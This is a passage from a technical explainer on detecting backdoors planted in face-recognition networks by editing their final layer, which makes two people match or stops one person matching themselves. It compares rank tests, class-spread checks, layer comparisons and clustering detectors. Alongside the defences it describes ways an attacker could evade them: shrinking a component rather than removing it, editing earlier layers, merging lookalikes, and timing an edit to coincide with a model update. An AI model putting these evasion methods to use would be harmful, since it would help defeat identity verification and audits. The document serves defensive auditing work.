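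Low-rank adapters are harder to check. A developer using this popular method freezes *W*, trains two thin matrices and adds their product to *W*. The product often has a rank between 4 and 64, so even a legitimate adapter produces a low-rank difference, and low rank alone is not evidence of an attack. The auditor also has to check the directions of the change. Training an adapter on photos of a company's employees might well produce changes that point towards the employees' centroids, but training a model to recognise people should not erase those directions. A plain projection erases the direction *x*, so the row *x*ᵀ*W* computed from the suspect's matrix is zero. A clearly nonzero row rules out this plain form of the attack, but not other forms.

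Someone may also retrain the last layer after the attack, perhaps unaware of it. Whether this makes the zero singular value nonzero depends on the training method. FaceNet's triplet loss depends only on the distances between embeddings, so if all the embeddings are perpendicular to *x*, the gradients with respect to them are too. Plain gradient descent then leaves the singular value at zero however long training lasts, provided that the network adds no shift along *x* after the layer. ArcFace training compares each embedding with a centre that may have a component along *x*, so it can restore the missing direction. Optimisers that rescale the step for each weight separately, such as Adam, can restore it with any loss.

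Rounding weights to fewer digits, which many people do to save memory, also fills the gap. In a rough calculation for a 512-by-1,024 matrix whose clean weights are random with a standard deviation of 1, the singular values run from about 9 to about 55. A projection reduces one of them to zero and adds a singular value of about 32 to the difference from the clean matrix. A random disturbance with standard deviation ε then raises that zero to about 22.6ε and adds singular values of up to about 54.6ε to the difference.

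| Disturbance after the edit | ε | Former zero (other singular values start near 9) | Largest singular value the disturbance adds to the difference (the edit's own is 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding to 16-bit floating point | 0.0002 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Rounding to 8 bits | 0.009 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Random retraining by a tenth of a typical weight | 0.1 | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 0.15 | 3.4 | 8.2 |

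The figures for 8 and 4 bits assume evenly spaced levels that cover four standard deviations on either side of zero. With these levels, the singular value that was zero is still by far the smallest after rounding to 8 bits, but after rounding to 4 bits it is more than a third of the next smallest. The gap would probably close sooner in a trained matrix, whose smallest ordinary singular values can be much smaller than those of a random matrix. Both disturbances affect the subtraction less, because the edit's singular value is still about four times the largest singular value that 4-bit rounding adds.

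### What a file hash settles

Comparing file hashes is much simpler than any of this, and an auditor should do it first if a trusted publisher has posted one. A match shows that nobody changed the file after it was published, but the published model could already have a backdoor. Khan and colleagues point out that an attacker who poisons the training data acts before there is a finished file to hash, so the publisher would post the correct hash of a backdoored model.

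A mismatch is harder to interpret, because saving the same weights in another format or rounding them to 16 bits changes the hash as completely as an attack does. Khan and colleagues add that an attacker can time the edit to coincide with a model update, when everyone expects the file to change.

If the suspect model's hash doesn't match the published one, the auditor can download the original, use the published hash to verify the download, and compare the two models layer by layer. If only the last layer differs, that layer was either fine-tuned or edited by a method such as Weight Surgery. The auditor can subtract the original's last matrix from the suspect's and use the difference to investigate which.

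### Clean models with very small variances

An auditor without the weights can try a version of the rank test on the embeddings. Because a plain projection affects every embedding, the auditor can send in photos of any people and check whether the embeddings have zero variance in any direction. This takes well over 512 photos, because a smaller set of embeddings can't span a 512-dimensional space and would have zero variance in some directions for any model.

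The result is hard to interpret because the embeddings of several leading clean recognisers already vary very little outside a lower-dimensional subspace, a pattern that Bowditch et al. call a variance dichotomy. The degree of concentration also differs between models. *Breaking High Confidence* (2026), which studies face impersonation attacks, found this by comparing the singular values of several recognisers' embeddings of one large collection of face photos. In models with less concentrated spectra, embeddings of LFW photos lay farther from a 100-dimensional subspace constructed for the study.

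Suppose that 128 of a clean model's 512 directions account for 99% of the variance. If the embeddings are scaled to length one, their standard deviation is about 0.088 in each of those directions and 0.005 in each of the other 384. An auditor who treated low-variance directions as a sign of tampering would flag those 384, even though the model is clean.

A direction with zero variance would still be unusual in such a model, but the auditor may not be able to detect it. If the service rounds each number in the embedding to two decimal places, the rounding adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.003 in every direction. A lost direction would then have a measured standard deviation of about 0.003, and a naturally weak one about 0.006. Weak directions in a real model probably vary in strength, so some could easily be mistaken for the lost one.

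The same concentration weakly protects these models against Weight Surgery, probably because the attack relies on unrelated directions being almost perpendicular, and they are less so when the embeddings occupy fewer dimensions. With 64 effective dimensions instead of 512, the typical cosine between two random directions rises from 0.044 to 0.125. Removing one person's centroid then disturbs other people's embeddings more, and more pairs of the target's photos still match.

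A reference model removes much of the ambiguity about small variances. The auditor can send the same photos through both models and look for a direction in which the reference's embeddings vary but the suspect's do not. A direction that had little variance before any edit should have little variance in both models.

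## Checking the spread and separation of classes

An auditor who has several photos of each of a set of known people can look for the effects of a backdoor by embedding the photos, then flagging anyone whose embeddings are too spread out and any two people whose centroids are too close. This check needs only the embeddings, not the weights, and doesn't depend on how the attacker made the edit. An attacker who restores the last layer's rank to hide a projection still needs the shattered person's photos to fail to match each other, so their embeddings must still lie far apart.

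### Measuring spread and separation

Scale the embeddings of a person's *n* photos to length one and call them *u*₁ to *u*ₙ. The mean pairwise cosine is the average over all pairs of different photos:

c̄ = (sum of uᵢ · uⱼ over all pairs i < j) / (n(n − 1)/2)

The mean resultant length is the length of the average embedding:

R = ‖u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ‖ / n

It is 1 if all the embeddings point the same way and 0 if they cancel out. Squaring *R* multiplies every photo's embedding by every other and also by itself, which gives

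R² = 1/n + (1 − 1/n) c̄

*R* is quicker to compute, but it depends on the number of photos. If the embeddings of a person's photos are all perpendicular to each other, *R* is 0.71 with two photos and 0.32 with ten, while c̄ is zero in both cases. The within-person distance that Leroy and colleagues use also depends on the number of photos, because it counts each photo's zero distance to itself. For cosine distance it equals 1 − *R*², and with two photos it is half the distance between them. An auditor with more photos of some people than of others should therefore compare c̄.

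For two people A and B, let c̄(A,B) be the average cosine over all pairs with one photo of each. The cosine of the angle between their centroids is then

cos(A, B) = c̄(A,B) / (R(A) R(B))

Averaging a person's photos removes much of what is peculiar to each one, so the centroids of two merged people lie closer together than their individual photos do. The table gives the values for the earlier worked example, in which every photo lies 35° from its person's centroid and two strangers' centroids are 90° apart.

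| Photos per person | *R*, clean | *R*, shattered | Angle between centroids, merged | Angle between centroids, merged and rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 48° | 37° |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 33° | 24° |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.32 | 24° | 18° |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 18° | 13° |

No published study appears to have measured how well this audit finds shattered or merged classes. Zehavi and colleagues propose only the rank test, and Khan and colleagues test individual pairs of photos by comparing two layers of the network.

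The success rates of the attacks give some idea of what the audit would find. In the main FaceNet experiment, 97.41% of the pairs of a shattered person's photos failed to match, or about 44 of the 45 pairs that ten photos provide. The clean model made errors on 0.65% of the benchmark's pairs. Even if all these errors were on matched pairs, an average person would have fewer than one failure in 45. Merging succeeded on 94.82% of mixed pairs, or about 95 of the 100 pairs formed from ten photos of each person. An average target should therefore be easy to spot, but some uninvolved people fail to match far more often than others.

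### How many photos of each person

Sampling error is a minor problem because it is small compared with the effect of shattering, which lowers c̄ from 0.67 to about zero. If the angle between a photo and the centroid has a standard deviation of 8°, the standard error of c̄ is about 0.06 with five photos and 0.04 with ten.

Bad photos matter more. Each of a person's *n* photos appears in 2/*n* of the pairs, so a single useless one, with a cosine near zero to all the others, lowers c̄ from 0.67 to 0.67 × (1 − 2/*n*). If the auditor flags anyone whose c̄ is below 0.34, halfway between the clean and shattered values, one bad photo will get an innocent person with three or four photos flagged. With five photos, c̄ falls only to 0.40. With ten, two bad photos leave c̄ above the threshold, at 0.42, but three lower it to 0.31. Five photos is therefore a reasonable minimum, and ten is comfortable.

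The photos should also come from different occasions. Many collections have too few photos per person. LFW averages 2.3, while the celebrity photos that Leroy and colleagues analysed include about 30 for each of 1,965 people. A passport office may have only one recent photo of each holder, in which case it can't measure spread. It can still look for merged pairs by comparing single photos, but less reliably.

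Labels must come from something other than the audited model. Suppose a company adds to each employee's file every camera image that the model matches to that employee. If a backdoor shatters an employee's class, the file will contain only the few images that happened to match, and will look normal. If it merges the class with another person's, the file will contain both people's images under one name.

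### Setting the limits

An auditor can use the suspect model itself to learn what is normal, because the attack barely changes the angles between uninvolved people's photos. The simplest method is to measure c̄ for many people and flag the lowest few per cent, but this flags people even in a clean model. *Watchlist Risk Assessment using Multiparametric Cost and Relative Entropy* (2020) uses such a rule to label people as hard to recognise. It takes the 2.5% with the lowest scores between their own photos, which is 15 of its 568 people. The same rule would flag 250 people in a 10,000-person gallery (the operator's set of enrolled people).

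A fixed limit avoids this, but the auditor needs to know its false positive rate. If none of 500 people believed to be clean falls below the limit, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/500, or 0.6%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a gallery of 10,000 clean people would produce about 60 false alarms. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 clean people with no false alarms.

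An attacker can also keep c̄ above the limit by shrinking the component along the target's centroid instead of removing it. In the worked example, shrinking it to 57% of its length lowers c̄ from 0.67 to 0.40, so a limit of 0.34 would not flag the person. The typical angle between two photos is then 66°, so most pairs fail to match at a threshold of 63°. Some pairs would still match, so the attack would succeed less often than if the component were removed. Nobody seems to have tested this version.

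An auditor with a reference model would be able to detect it by sending the same photos through the reference model and the audited one, then looking for a person whose c̄ has fallen much more than everyone else's. Blurred photos or photos taken decades apart should give a low c̄ in both models, so these innocent causes largely cancel out. *EmInspector* (2024) makes a similar comparison for trigger backdoors in general image models. It takes 50 images per class and measures the gap between the attacker's target class and the other classes, in a clean model and in a backdoored one.

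Unlike subtracting weight matrices, this comparison doesn't require the suspect's original, because it measures each angle within one model. Any competent recogniser can serve as the reference, though the auditor has to allow for differences in scale. Leroy and colleagues found average within-person cosine distances on LFW ranging from 0.28 to 0.37 in four clean recognisers, so comparing each person's rank or distance from the median is safer. The auditor may not even need to know that the reference is clean. *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection* (2024) uses two face recognisers together to detect trigger backdoors, without assuming that either is clean. Similarly, two models from unrelated sources are unlikely to have the same person shattered, so a large disagreement about one person is worth investigating whichever model is at fault.

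### Fifty million pairs

Looking for merged people takes many more comparisons than looking for shattered ones. A gallery of 10,000 people has 10,000 spreads to measure but 10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000 pairs of centroids to compare. An ordinary computer can compute the angles in seconds, but if one in a million pairs of unrelated people falls within the limit, the audit will flag about 50 pairs by mistake. If the model contains one merged pair, only about 2% of the flags will be correct. The number of pairs grows with the square of the gallery's size, so a gallery of a million people would produce about 500,000 false flags at the same rate.

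A rate this low is also hard to establish. The auditor would need to test at least three million clean pairs without a false alarm. That takes about 2,450 people, and probably more because pairs that share a person are not independent.

The auditor can reduce the false flags by setting the limit for centroids well below the matching threshold. If directions were random and spread evenly over 512 dimensions, practically no pair would come within 63°. But Bowditch et al. found that several real recognisers use far fewer dimensions. With 64 effective dimensions, about 7 in 100,000 random pairs would come within 63°, or some 3,600 pairs in this gallery. At a limit of 45°, the expected number of pairs falls to about 0.001, so almost all false flags would come from people whose faces the model places close together for some reason other than chance. The stricter limit should still catch merged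 centroids, since the table shows that ten photos per person bring them within about 24°.

An operator who is worried about 20 particular people can compare just those 20 with everyone in the gallery, which takes 199,790 comparisons. If each comparison has a one-in-a-million chance of a false flag, the expected number of false flags falls to 0.2.

A reviewer can look through even 50 flagged pairs. If the photos in a pair show Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson, the reviewer will know that something is wrong with the model. But an attacker who expects such a review can merge two people who look alike, and the reviewer may well attribute the match to their resemblance.

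### Innocent reasons for a flag

Biometrics researchers have long known that some people are harder to recognise than others. *How Unique Is a Face* (2021) describes Doddington's zoo, a traditional classification that uses animal names. Sheep are easy to recognise, goats are hard to recognise, lambs are easy to imitate, and wolves are good at imitating others. A goat looks to the auditor like a mildly shattered person, and a lamb and a wolf who match each other look like a merged pair.

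These labels depend on the conditions of the test. *Predicting Performance of a Face Recognition System Based on Image Quality* (2015) notes that a person's category can change with the lighting, and that pose, noise and blur also affect the scores between different people. *The Biometric Menagerie* (2012) found that the categories in iris recognition depend on how the operator calibrates the system. Someone who was a goat in an earlier test may therefore not be one in the audit. *Biometric zoos* (Teli, Beveridge and colleagues, 2011) treats as an empirical question whether a goat for one algorithm is also a goat for another. This matters when the auditor's reference model is unrelated to the suspect model, because a person who is a goat only in the suspect model would look like an attacker's target.

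Wu, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Goldilocks Test Sets for Face Verification*, measured several innocent causes on 15 recognisers. Each of their three tests has 3,000 matched and 3,000 mismatched pairs, so guessing scores 50%. Matched pairs differ in the tested attribute, while mismatched pairs share it. In the facial hair test, for instance, matched pairs show one man clean-shaven and with a full beard, and mismatched pairs show two men with full beards. Average accuracy was about 93% for facial hair, 83% for exposure (very dark and very bright photos) and 72% for identical twins. In the twins test, matched pairs differed in pose or in whether the photo was taken indoors. The same recognisers averaged about 94% on a well-known benchmark of large pose differences.

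The researchers looked for hard pairs, so the figures don't show how often an auditor would meet these problems. When they first chose the twin pairs purely by how similar the embeddings were, no recogniser did better than guessing, so they had to make the test easier. Unrelated lookalikes are less of a problem. Wu and colleagues report that current models score over 97% on earlier test sets of these lookalikes.

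The auditor should first check whether the two people in a flagged pair are twins or other close relatives. A reference model helps because it should also place twins close together. But closeness in the reference model doesn't rule out a backdoor, since an attacker may have merged two relatives who were already close.

Age gaps can widen a person's cone. When Wu and colleagues tested facial hair, they left out matched pairs taken more than five years apart to keep age from affecting the result. An auditor can similarly measure c̄ separately for photos from the same few years. If the cone is wide only because the person aged, photos from one period should match well, whereas a shattered person's photos should still mostly fail to match.

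Labelling errors can mimic both backdoors. If a file of ten photos contains five of one person and five of another, c̄ is about 0.30 in the worked example, low enough to flag the person as shattered. If a database lists one person under two names, the two centroids nearly coincide, as in a merge. Such errors occur even in police mugshots, which Wu and colleagues used to build two of their tests. They discarded 44 pairs from one test because of wrong identities. The individual cosines usually distinguish a mixed file from a shattered person, because photos in a mixed file form two groups that match well internally, whereas a shattered person's photos mostly don't match one another.

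Sex and ethnicity affect the rate of false flags for whole groups. Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* that people who share such an attribute occupy a common lower-dimensional part of the feature space. Leroy and colleagues tested 40 attributes and found that most of them affect the distances between different people. A limit set on a mixed population is therefore too loose for one whose members share these attributes. Suppose men and women are equally common in the clean sample and all false matches occur between people of the same sex. An average rate of one false match per million pairs then means two per million among men, so a gallery of 10,000 men would produce about 100 false flags instead of 50. If false matches also require both people to belong to the same one of four equally common ethnic groups, a gallery drawn from one sex and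 one group would produce about 400. Auditors should set separate limits for these groups where they have enough photos.

### Photos without names

An auditor with no labels can group the photos by their embeddings. A simple clustering method links any two photos if the angle between their embeddings is below the matching threshold, then treats each connected group as one person. This unsupervised clustering of identities is a different task from clustering a training set to find poisoned samples.

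Clustering can reveal a merge to someone who doesn't know either person's name, because the photos of both people end up in one group and anyone who looks through it will see two faces. But linking every pair of photos that match also joins people the backdoor didn't merge. Ten photos each of 10,000 people make about five billion pairs, so a false match rate of one in a million adds about 5,000 wrong links. A single wrong link joins two people's groups, and several can form a long chain. Requiring a low average angle between two groups before joining them reduces this problem.

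Shattering is much harder to see without labels. Zehavi and colleagues describe it as splitting one class into many classes with a single member each, so ten photos of a shattered person look like one photo each of ten strangers. If a street camera's collection already has 4,000 people who appear only once, the attack raises the number of single photos to 4,010, and nothing links the ten extra photos to each other.

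A class can also split into clusters when there is no backdoor. *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (2023) used 12 people with more than 2,600 images each in its face experiments. Images of one person varied more in feature space than images of one class in its other tasks, and some clean classes formed several distinct clusters. Finding two clusters for the same person is therefore not unusual in itself.

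If the photos have no labels, the auditor can cluster them with a reference model, treat each cluster as a class, and measure its spread in the suspect model. Ten photos that form a tight group in the reference model but scatter in the suspect model deserve a closer look, even if nobody knows who the person is.

### Whom to examine

The main objection to this audit is that the auditor does not know whom the attacker chose. If the target is equally likely to be any of *P* people and the auditor has photos of *m* of them, the chance of having the target's photos is *m*/*P*. With photos of 10,000 people in a city of a million, that is 1%. Finding a merge requires photos of both people, and the chance of having both is *m*(*m* − 1)/(*P*(*P* − 1)), or about one in 10,000. If the attacker shattered ten people in one model, the chance of having photos of at least one of them is about 10%. These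 figures are upper limits on the chance of detection, because the test may miss a target whose photos the auditor has.

A gallery operator can reply that the gallery already contains everyone who matters. An attacker who wants to get someone past a watchlist has to shatter a person on that list, because the system flags only people on it. An operator with several independently labelled photos of everyone on the list can therefore check every possible target of this attack. The operator can also repeat the audit as the list grows. Each new person requires one measurement of spread and one comparison with each existing centroid. In a gallery of 10,000, at one false match per million comparisons, this would falsely flag about one new person in a hundred.

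The reply works less well for merging. The employee or passport holder whose identity the attacker wants to use is in the gallery, but the impostor probably isn't. The operator could compare the gallery with a large collection of outsiders, but the impostor may not be among them. Comparing 10,000 employees with 100,000 outsiders would also mean checking a billion pairs, which would produce about 1,000 false flags at the same rate. If the operator has photos of the employee but not the impostor, the merge may leave nothing unusual, because an attacker can rescale the merged cone to its normal width.

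The objection applies fully to cameras that follow unknown people from street to street. There is no gallery, and the operator may never have heard of the person whose sightings the model fails to link.

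## Comparing the final layer with an earlier layer

An operator who doesn't know whom the attacker chose can instead check every pair of photos as the system compares it. Khan and colleagues built such a check to detect Weight Surgery, which edits only the last linear layer and leaves every earlier layer computing what it did in the clean model. If an earlier layer places two photos far apart and the last layer places them close together, someone may have merged the two people. The operator needs the earlier layer's output and some labelled clean photos, but no reference model.

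### Choosing the earlier layer

The comparison works only if the earlier layer can already distinguish people fairly well. Zehavi and colleagues found that, for images of one person, the vectors entering FaceNet's last layer already form a cone. Khan and colleagues measured how accurately distances at various depths separate same-person pairs from different-person pairs, and found that the deepest layers did best. They chose what they call the last non-linear layer, where distances separate the pairs with 99% accuracy.

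In the code of a public version of FaceNet for the R programming language (*R/models-facenet.R*), this layer is a convolution in the network's final block. It produces 1,792 numbers for each cell of a coarse grid laid over the image. For a photo of 160 by 160 pixels, the grid is 3 by 3, which makes 16,128 numbers. The network then adds the output of the previous block, averages over the grid and passes the resulting 1,792 numbers to the last linear layer, which turns them into 512. Khan and colleagues join the convolution's outputs into one vector and treat it as if it were an embedding.

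### From two distances to an alarm

For each pair of photos, the method computes the cosine distance *d* at both layers. The two distances can't be compared directly, because a distance typical of two different people at one layer may be unusual at the other. Khan and colleagues therefore take 64 clean pairs of the same person and 64 of different people, and fit a normal distribution to each group's distances at each layer. They compute these distances with the suspect model itself, since the attack barely affects people who aren't involved in it.

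Let *p*ₛ(*d*) be the height of the same-person curve at the observed distance and *p*_d(*d*) the height of the different-person curve. The relative likelihood at that layer is

L = p_d(d) / (pₛ(d) + p_d(d))

It is close to 0 if the distance is typical of one person's photos and close to 1 if it is typical of two people's. The method then takes the absolute difference between the layers,

Δ = |L(last) − L(earlier)|

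and flags the pair if Δ is at least a threshold γ.

The numbers in this example are invented. At the earlier layer, same-person distances average 0.35 and different-person distances average 0.70, both with a standard deviation of 0.08. At the last layer, the averages are 0.35 and 1.00, and both standard deviations are 0.10. An attacker has merged people A and B, and the system compares a photo of A with a photo of B. The distance between the two photos is 0.66 at the earlier layer and 0.42 at the last.

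When both curves have the same standard deviation σ, the ratio of their heights is

p_d / pₛ = exp( ((d − μₛ)² − (d − μ_d)²) / (2σ²) )

where μₛ and μ_d are the two averages. At the earlier layer this gives exp((0.0961 − 0.0016) / 0.0128), or about 1,600, so *L* is 0.999. At the last layer it gives exp((0.0049 − 0.3364) / 0.02), which is less than one in ten million, so *L* is practically 0. The difference Δ is 0.999, and any reasonable threshold would flag the pair.

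The table adds four other pairs, also invented, with the same curves.

| Pair | Earlier distance | *L*, earlier | Last distance | *L*, last | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged people, A and B | 0.66 | 0.999 | 0.42 | 0.000 | 0.999 |
| Unaffected person | 0.40 | 0.001 | 0.45 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Shattered person, photos far apart | 0.40 | 0.001 | 0.95 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Shattered person, photos less far apart | 0.40 | 0.001 | 0.70 | 0.835 | 0.834 |
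| Merged lookalikes | 0.50 | 0.203 | 0.40 | 0.000 | 0.203 |

A high γ excludes all but large differences in *L* between the two layers. Δ can reach 0.98 only if *L* is at least 0.98 at one layer and at most 0.02 at the other. The earlier layer misclassifies about 1% of pairs, but many of those errors will be borderline cases, which is probably why the false positive rate can be far below 1%.

Khan and colleagues set γ using clean pairs only. They fix a target false positive rate, find the γ that achieves it, and then measure how many attacked pairs the check flags. An operator can do the same without having seen an attack, but needs far more pairs than the 128 used to fit the curves. The strictest false positive rate Khan and colleagues use, 0.000016, is one false alarm in 62,500 clean pairs. About 355 photos yield that many pairs, but nearly all of those pairs would show two different people,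 and pairs that share a photo are not independent.

The operator should also set γ on photos like those the system will receive. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) warn in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* that a detector can perform very differently in practice if its developers tuned the threshold on their test data. A γ chosen on LFW's press photographs may well produce a different false positive rate on dim footage from a street camera.

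### Results on 2,000 attacked models

Khan and colleagues tested the check on their 2,000 attacked copies of FaceNet, half with one merged pair each and half with four shattered people each, all chosen at random. They used weights trained on VGGFace2 and ran the evaluation on LFW. They report recall, the share of attacked photo pairs that the check flags.

For merging, recall was 95.6% at a false positive rate of 0.001, 92.5% at 0.0001 and 88.9% at 0.000016. For shattering, it was 92.0% at 0.001 and 82.1% at the strictest setting, for which the paper does not give a false positive rate.

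Some of the misses may be harmless, because if the attack fails on a pair, both layers classify the pair correctly and there is no disagreement to detect. In the comparable experiment by Zehavi and colleagues, merging failed on about 5% of pairs, roughly the share that the check missed at the first setting. Shattering failed on fewer than 3% of pairs, but the check missed 8%, so the attack probably worked on some of the missed pairs. This comparison is rough because the two groups attacked different random people, and Khan and colleagues do not report how many of the missed pairs were failed attacks.

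Shattering is harder to detect than merging because it widens angles unevenly, while merging brings most pairs well inside the same-person range. In the invented example, the two curves for the last layer cross at a distance of 0.675, which would be a natural matching threshold, but Δ doesn't reach 0.98 until the distance is about 0.74. If the distance between two photos of a shattered person falls between these values, the photos fail to match, as the attacker wants, and don't set off the alarm.

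Recall is measured on single pairs of photos, so an auditor with several photos of each person can do better. Ten photos of each of two merged people form 100 pairs, about 96 of which would be flagged at the first setting. Two uninvolved people would average 0.1 false alarms in 100 pairs. An auditor who investigates only when at least half the pairs are flagged should therefore find nearly every merge of this kind with very few false alarms. The main exceptions would be people for whom the earlier layer is consistently wrong, since their pairs would tend to be flagged together.

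### Many targets in one model

Both the check and the model become less reliable as an attacker adds targets. When Khan and colleagues merged 40 pairs of people in one model, its benign accuracy fell from 99.8% to 89.8%. On a benchmark of 6,000 pairs, that is about 600 extra errors, which any routine test would reveal. Shattering 40 people lowered accuracy by at most about 3 points, or about 180 extra errors, which someone who knows the original score could still notice.

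Both attacks remove 40 directions from the feature space, so that number alone doesn't explain why merging degrades the model more. The rescaling that can follow each merge may contribute, because it stretches the space for everyone. Khan and colleagues report that merging many people causes more false matches among uninvolved people. The distortion also makes the check less reliable, because the curves for the last layer come from the same space and start to overlap.

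An attacker who wants to stay hidden will choose few targets, so the results for one merged pair or four shattered people are more relevant than those for 40.

### What an alarm means when attacks are rare

A false positive rate of one in a thousand sounds low, but nearly all the pairs that a working system compares are clean. If π is the share of comparisons that involve a backdoor, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, Bayes' theorem gives the chance that an alarm is real:

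P(attack | alarm) = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

Suppose one comparison in a million involves merged people, though nobody knows the true rate. A million comparisons then produce about one real alarm and, at the first setting, 1,000 false ones. The strictest setting produces 16 false alarms, so about one alarm in 19 is real.

| Share of comparisons attacked | *f* = 0.001, *r* = 95.6% | *f* = 0.0001, *r* = 92.5% | *f* = 0.000016, *r* = 88.9% |
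|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% of alarms real | 0.9% | 5.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8.7% | 48% | 85% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 99% | 99.8% |

Small errors in *f* matter when *f* is this low. In their abstract, Khan and colleagues round the strictest rate down to 0.00001, which would make one alarm in 12 real instead of one in 19.

Security researchers have long known about this problem. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small computer network that logs a million records a day, of which 20 come from intruders. Even if a detector catches every intrusion, its false alarm rate must be about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits such a detector much more than its recall does, and expected that staff who see mostly false alarms would learn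 to ignore every alarm. The table shows the same pattern, since moving from the first setting to the strictest lowers recall by 7 points but makes each alarm 55 times as likely to be real when attacks are one in a million.

Arp and colleagues warn that when attacks are rare, true and false positive rates can hide a detector's poor precision, where precision is the share of its alarms that are real. In their example, attacks make up about 1% of the data, and a detector looks excellent on a plot of those two rates although its precision is too low for many uses. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that clean pairs will outnumber attacked ones by several orders of magnitude, so they choose strict settings, but they do not report precision.

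Whether an operator can handle the false alarms depends on how many comparisons the system makes. Passport gates that check 100,000 travellers a day would produce 100 false alarms a day at the first setting and one or two at the strictest, few enough for an officer to check. A street-camera system that compares 10,000 sightings with one another makes about 50 million comparisons and would produce 800 false alarms even at the strictest setting.

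The formula for *L* also assumes that same-person and different-person pairs are equally likely, but at passport gates nearly all travellers use their own passport. Khan and colleagues suggest including the true proportions in future work. If only one pair in 1,000 shows different people, this correction would lower *L* at the earlier layer for the merged pair in the worked example from 0.999 to about 0.62. The operator would then have to choose a lower γ to catch that pair.

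### Lookalikes

The check depends on the earlier layer clearly separating two different people. Khan and colleagues expect it to catch a merge of Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson easily, but to have trouble with people who look alike. In the last row of the table of invented pairs, for example, the earlier layer already places the merged lookalikes fairly close together, so the two layers' results differ little.

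They do not report recall separately for lookalikes, but Zehavi and colleagues' benchmark results suggest the problem is real. The complete, unaltered FaceNet is wrong on 0.65% of LFW's pairs and on 5.15% of SLLFW's, where the mismatched pairs are similar-looking people. The earlier layer separates ordinary pairs less well than the complete network, and there is no reason to expect it to do better on lookalikes.

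The targets in the experiment were random, so the recall figures probably overstate how well the check would work against a careful attacker. Such an attacker has good reason to merge people who look alike anyway, since a border officer may also look at the passport photo.

### Other models and deeper edits

All 2,000 models were copies of one FaceNet network, so the results may not carry over to other recognisers. Khan and colleagues did not test the check on the newer recognisers that Bowditch et al. studied, or against the version of the attack adapted to them. The check also needs an earlier layer that separates people nearly as well as the last one, and the operator of another recogniser would have to measure whether it has one.

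Khan and colleagues measured false alarms on clean pairs, but every model in the experiment had a backdoor, so they did not test the check on honestly fine-tuned models. Suppose a developer retrains the last layer to recognise people in surgical masks. That layer may then correctly match masked photos that the earlier layer still places far apart, and the check would flag the improvement as an attack.

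The check should be harder to evade than the rank test, because the full-rank variant of Weight Surgery also leaves the earlier layers intact. This is a deduction; Khan and colleagues do not report testing that variant.

Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their check may fail if the attacker also alters earlier layers. Zehavi and colleagues assume that the attacker alters only the last layer, but someone who can edit the model file can edit any part of it. In the *R/models-facenet.R* code, the convolution that the check would use is a linear map of its inputs. An attacker could therefore multiply a projection into its weights, much as Weight Surgery does in the last layer, to bring merged people closer together there too. The operator could use a still earlier layer, but would lose accuracy. If the attacker instead plants the backdoor through training, the whole network may learn it, leaving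 no intact layer to compare with.

An attacker who edits earlier layers can't safely claim to have fine-tuned only the last one, because an auditor could disprove this by comparing the model with the public original.

### When the affected photos meet

The check can find a merge only when the system compares a photo of one merged person with a photo of the other, and a shattering only when it compares two photos of the shattered person. An operator who runs it as a one-off audit therefore has the same difficulty knowing whom to examine as with the measurements of spread and separation. Running the check permanently avoids some of this difficulty, because the impostor has to present their face and the other person's passport at the gate to use the backdoor, so the operator doesn't have to know either person in advance.

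Khan and colleagues consider the extra computation negligible, since the network already computes the earlier layer's output on the way to the embedding. But a system that stores only embeddings can't use the check straight away. The operator first has to run the enrolled photos through the network again and store the earlier layer's output for each one. That output is 16,128 numbers of four bytes each, or about 65 kilobytes per photo, compared with 2 kilobytes for the embedding. If the operator has deleted the photos, people will have to enrol again.

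## Clustering and spectral tests on training samples

The best-known geometric detectors look for trigger backdoors by examining the training samples rather than the finished model. They suit someone who trained a model on outside data and suspects that an attacker tampered with some of it. The attacker usually adds the trigger to images from outside a target class, relabels them as that class and mixes them into the training set. The target class then contains both clean and poisoned images, which the detectors try to separate by their embedding vectors.

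The two standard methods date from 2018 and were designed for closed-set classifiers. Developers still build on them. For example, *SCRUB-FL* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026) uses both to flag suspicious samples when many parties train one model together.

### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, run the whole training set through the trained network and record the output of the last hidden layer, which serves as the embedding. They then process each class separately:

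1. They compress each vector to 10 numbers with independent component analysis, which looks for directions along which the data vary independently. Distances in a space of very many dimensions tend to be similar, so clustering works better after compression.
2. They split the class in two with k-means. This method places two centres, assigns each sample to the nearer one, moves each centre to the mean of its samples, and repeats until the groups stop changing.
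3. They judge whether one of the groups, normally the smaller, is poisoned.

The third step is necessary because k-means returns two groups even for a clean class. Chen and colleagues describe three ways to do it, the quickest of which is to compare the sizes of the two groups. When 15% of a class was poisoned, the groups usually held about 15% and 85% of the samples, while clean classes split between 50/50 and 30/70.

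Another is the silhouette score. For each sample, let *a* be its average distance to the rest of its own group and *b* its average distance to the other group. The score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

averaged over the class. It is close to 1 if the groups are compact and far apart, and close to 0 if the split is arbitrary. Clean classes scored at most 0.11 and poisoned ones between 0.09 and 0.33, so the ranges overlapped slightly.

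The most reliable way to check whether a suspect group was poisoned also took the most computation. Chen and colleagues trained a new network without the group and used it to classify the group's samples. The network assigned most clean samples the label they already had, and most poisoned samples the class they originally came from.

With 10% of the data poisoned, the method separated poisoned from clean handwritten digits with 99.97% accuracy and made no errors on film reviews. It also made no errors on traffic signs with 15% or 33% of the data poisoned. These results are now mainly of historical interest because the attacks were simple and the triggers obvious.

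### Spectral signatures

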